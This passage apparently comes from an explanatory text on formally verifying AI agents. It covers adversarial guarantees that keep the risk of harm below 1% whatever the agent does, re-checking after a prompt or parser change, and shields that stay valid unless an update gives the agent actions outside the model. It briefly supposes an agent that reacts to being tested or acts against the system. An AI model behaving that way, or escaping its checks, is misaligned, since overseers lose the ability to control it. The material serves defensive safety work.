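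Treating the agent as an opponent is safer. If the rest of the system can keep the risk of harm below 1% whatever the agent does, that guarantee holds regardless of the agent's goal or how it reacts to being tested. But such a guarantee is harder to obtain, and a system that relies on the agent's cooperation will fail the check even if the agent would have cooperated.

### When the developer updates the agent

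A check of a fixed policy is valid only for that policy. For a language model, even a new prompt or parser changes the policy. Gross and colleagues also tested a taxi task, in which the DeepSeek model gave two invalid answers, so the policy they verified included the parser's rule for handling those answers.

If the model is small, the analyst can repeat the check. On the ice grid, the check took 14 seconds or less for four of the five language models. Keeping the agent's behaviour separate from the environment also saves work, because the estimates for the environment are still usable after the agent is updated. ProbGuard's chain combines the two, so a new agent requires new runs.

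A guarantee that holds for every strategy of an agent doesn't need to be checked again for each new policy. In the review example, the developer can replace the writer without changing the result, since the query allows the writer any behaviour in the model, but replacing the reviewer requires a new check. A shield with λ = 0 also remains valid when the agent behind it changes, unless the update lets the agent use a tool or take an action that the game doesn't include.
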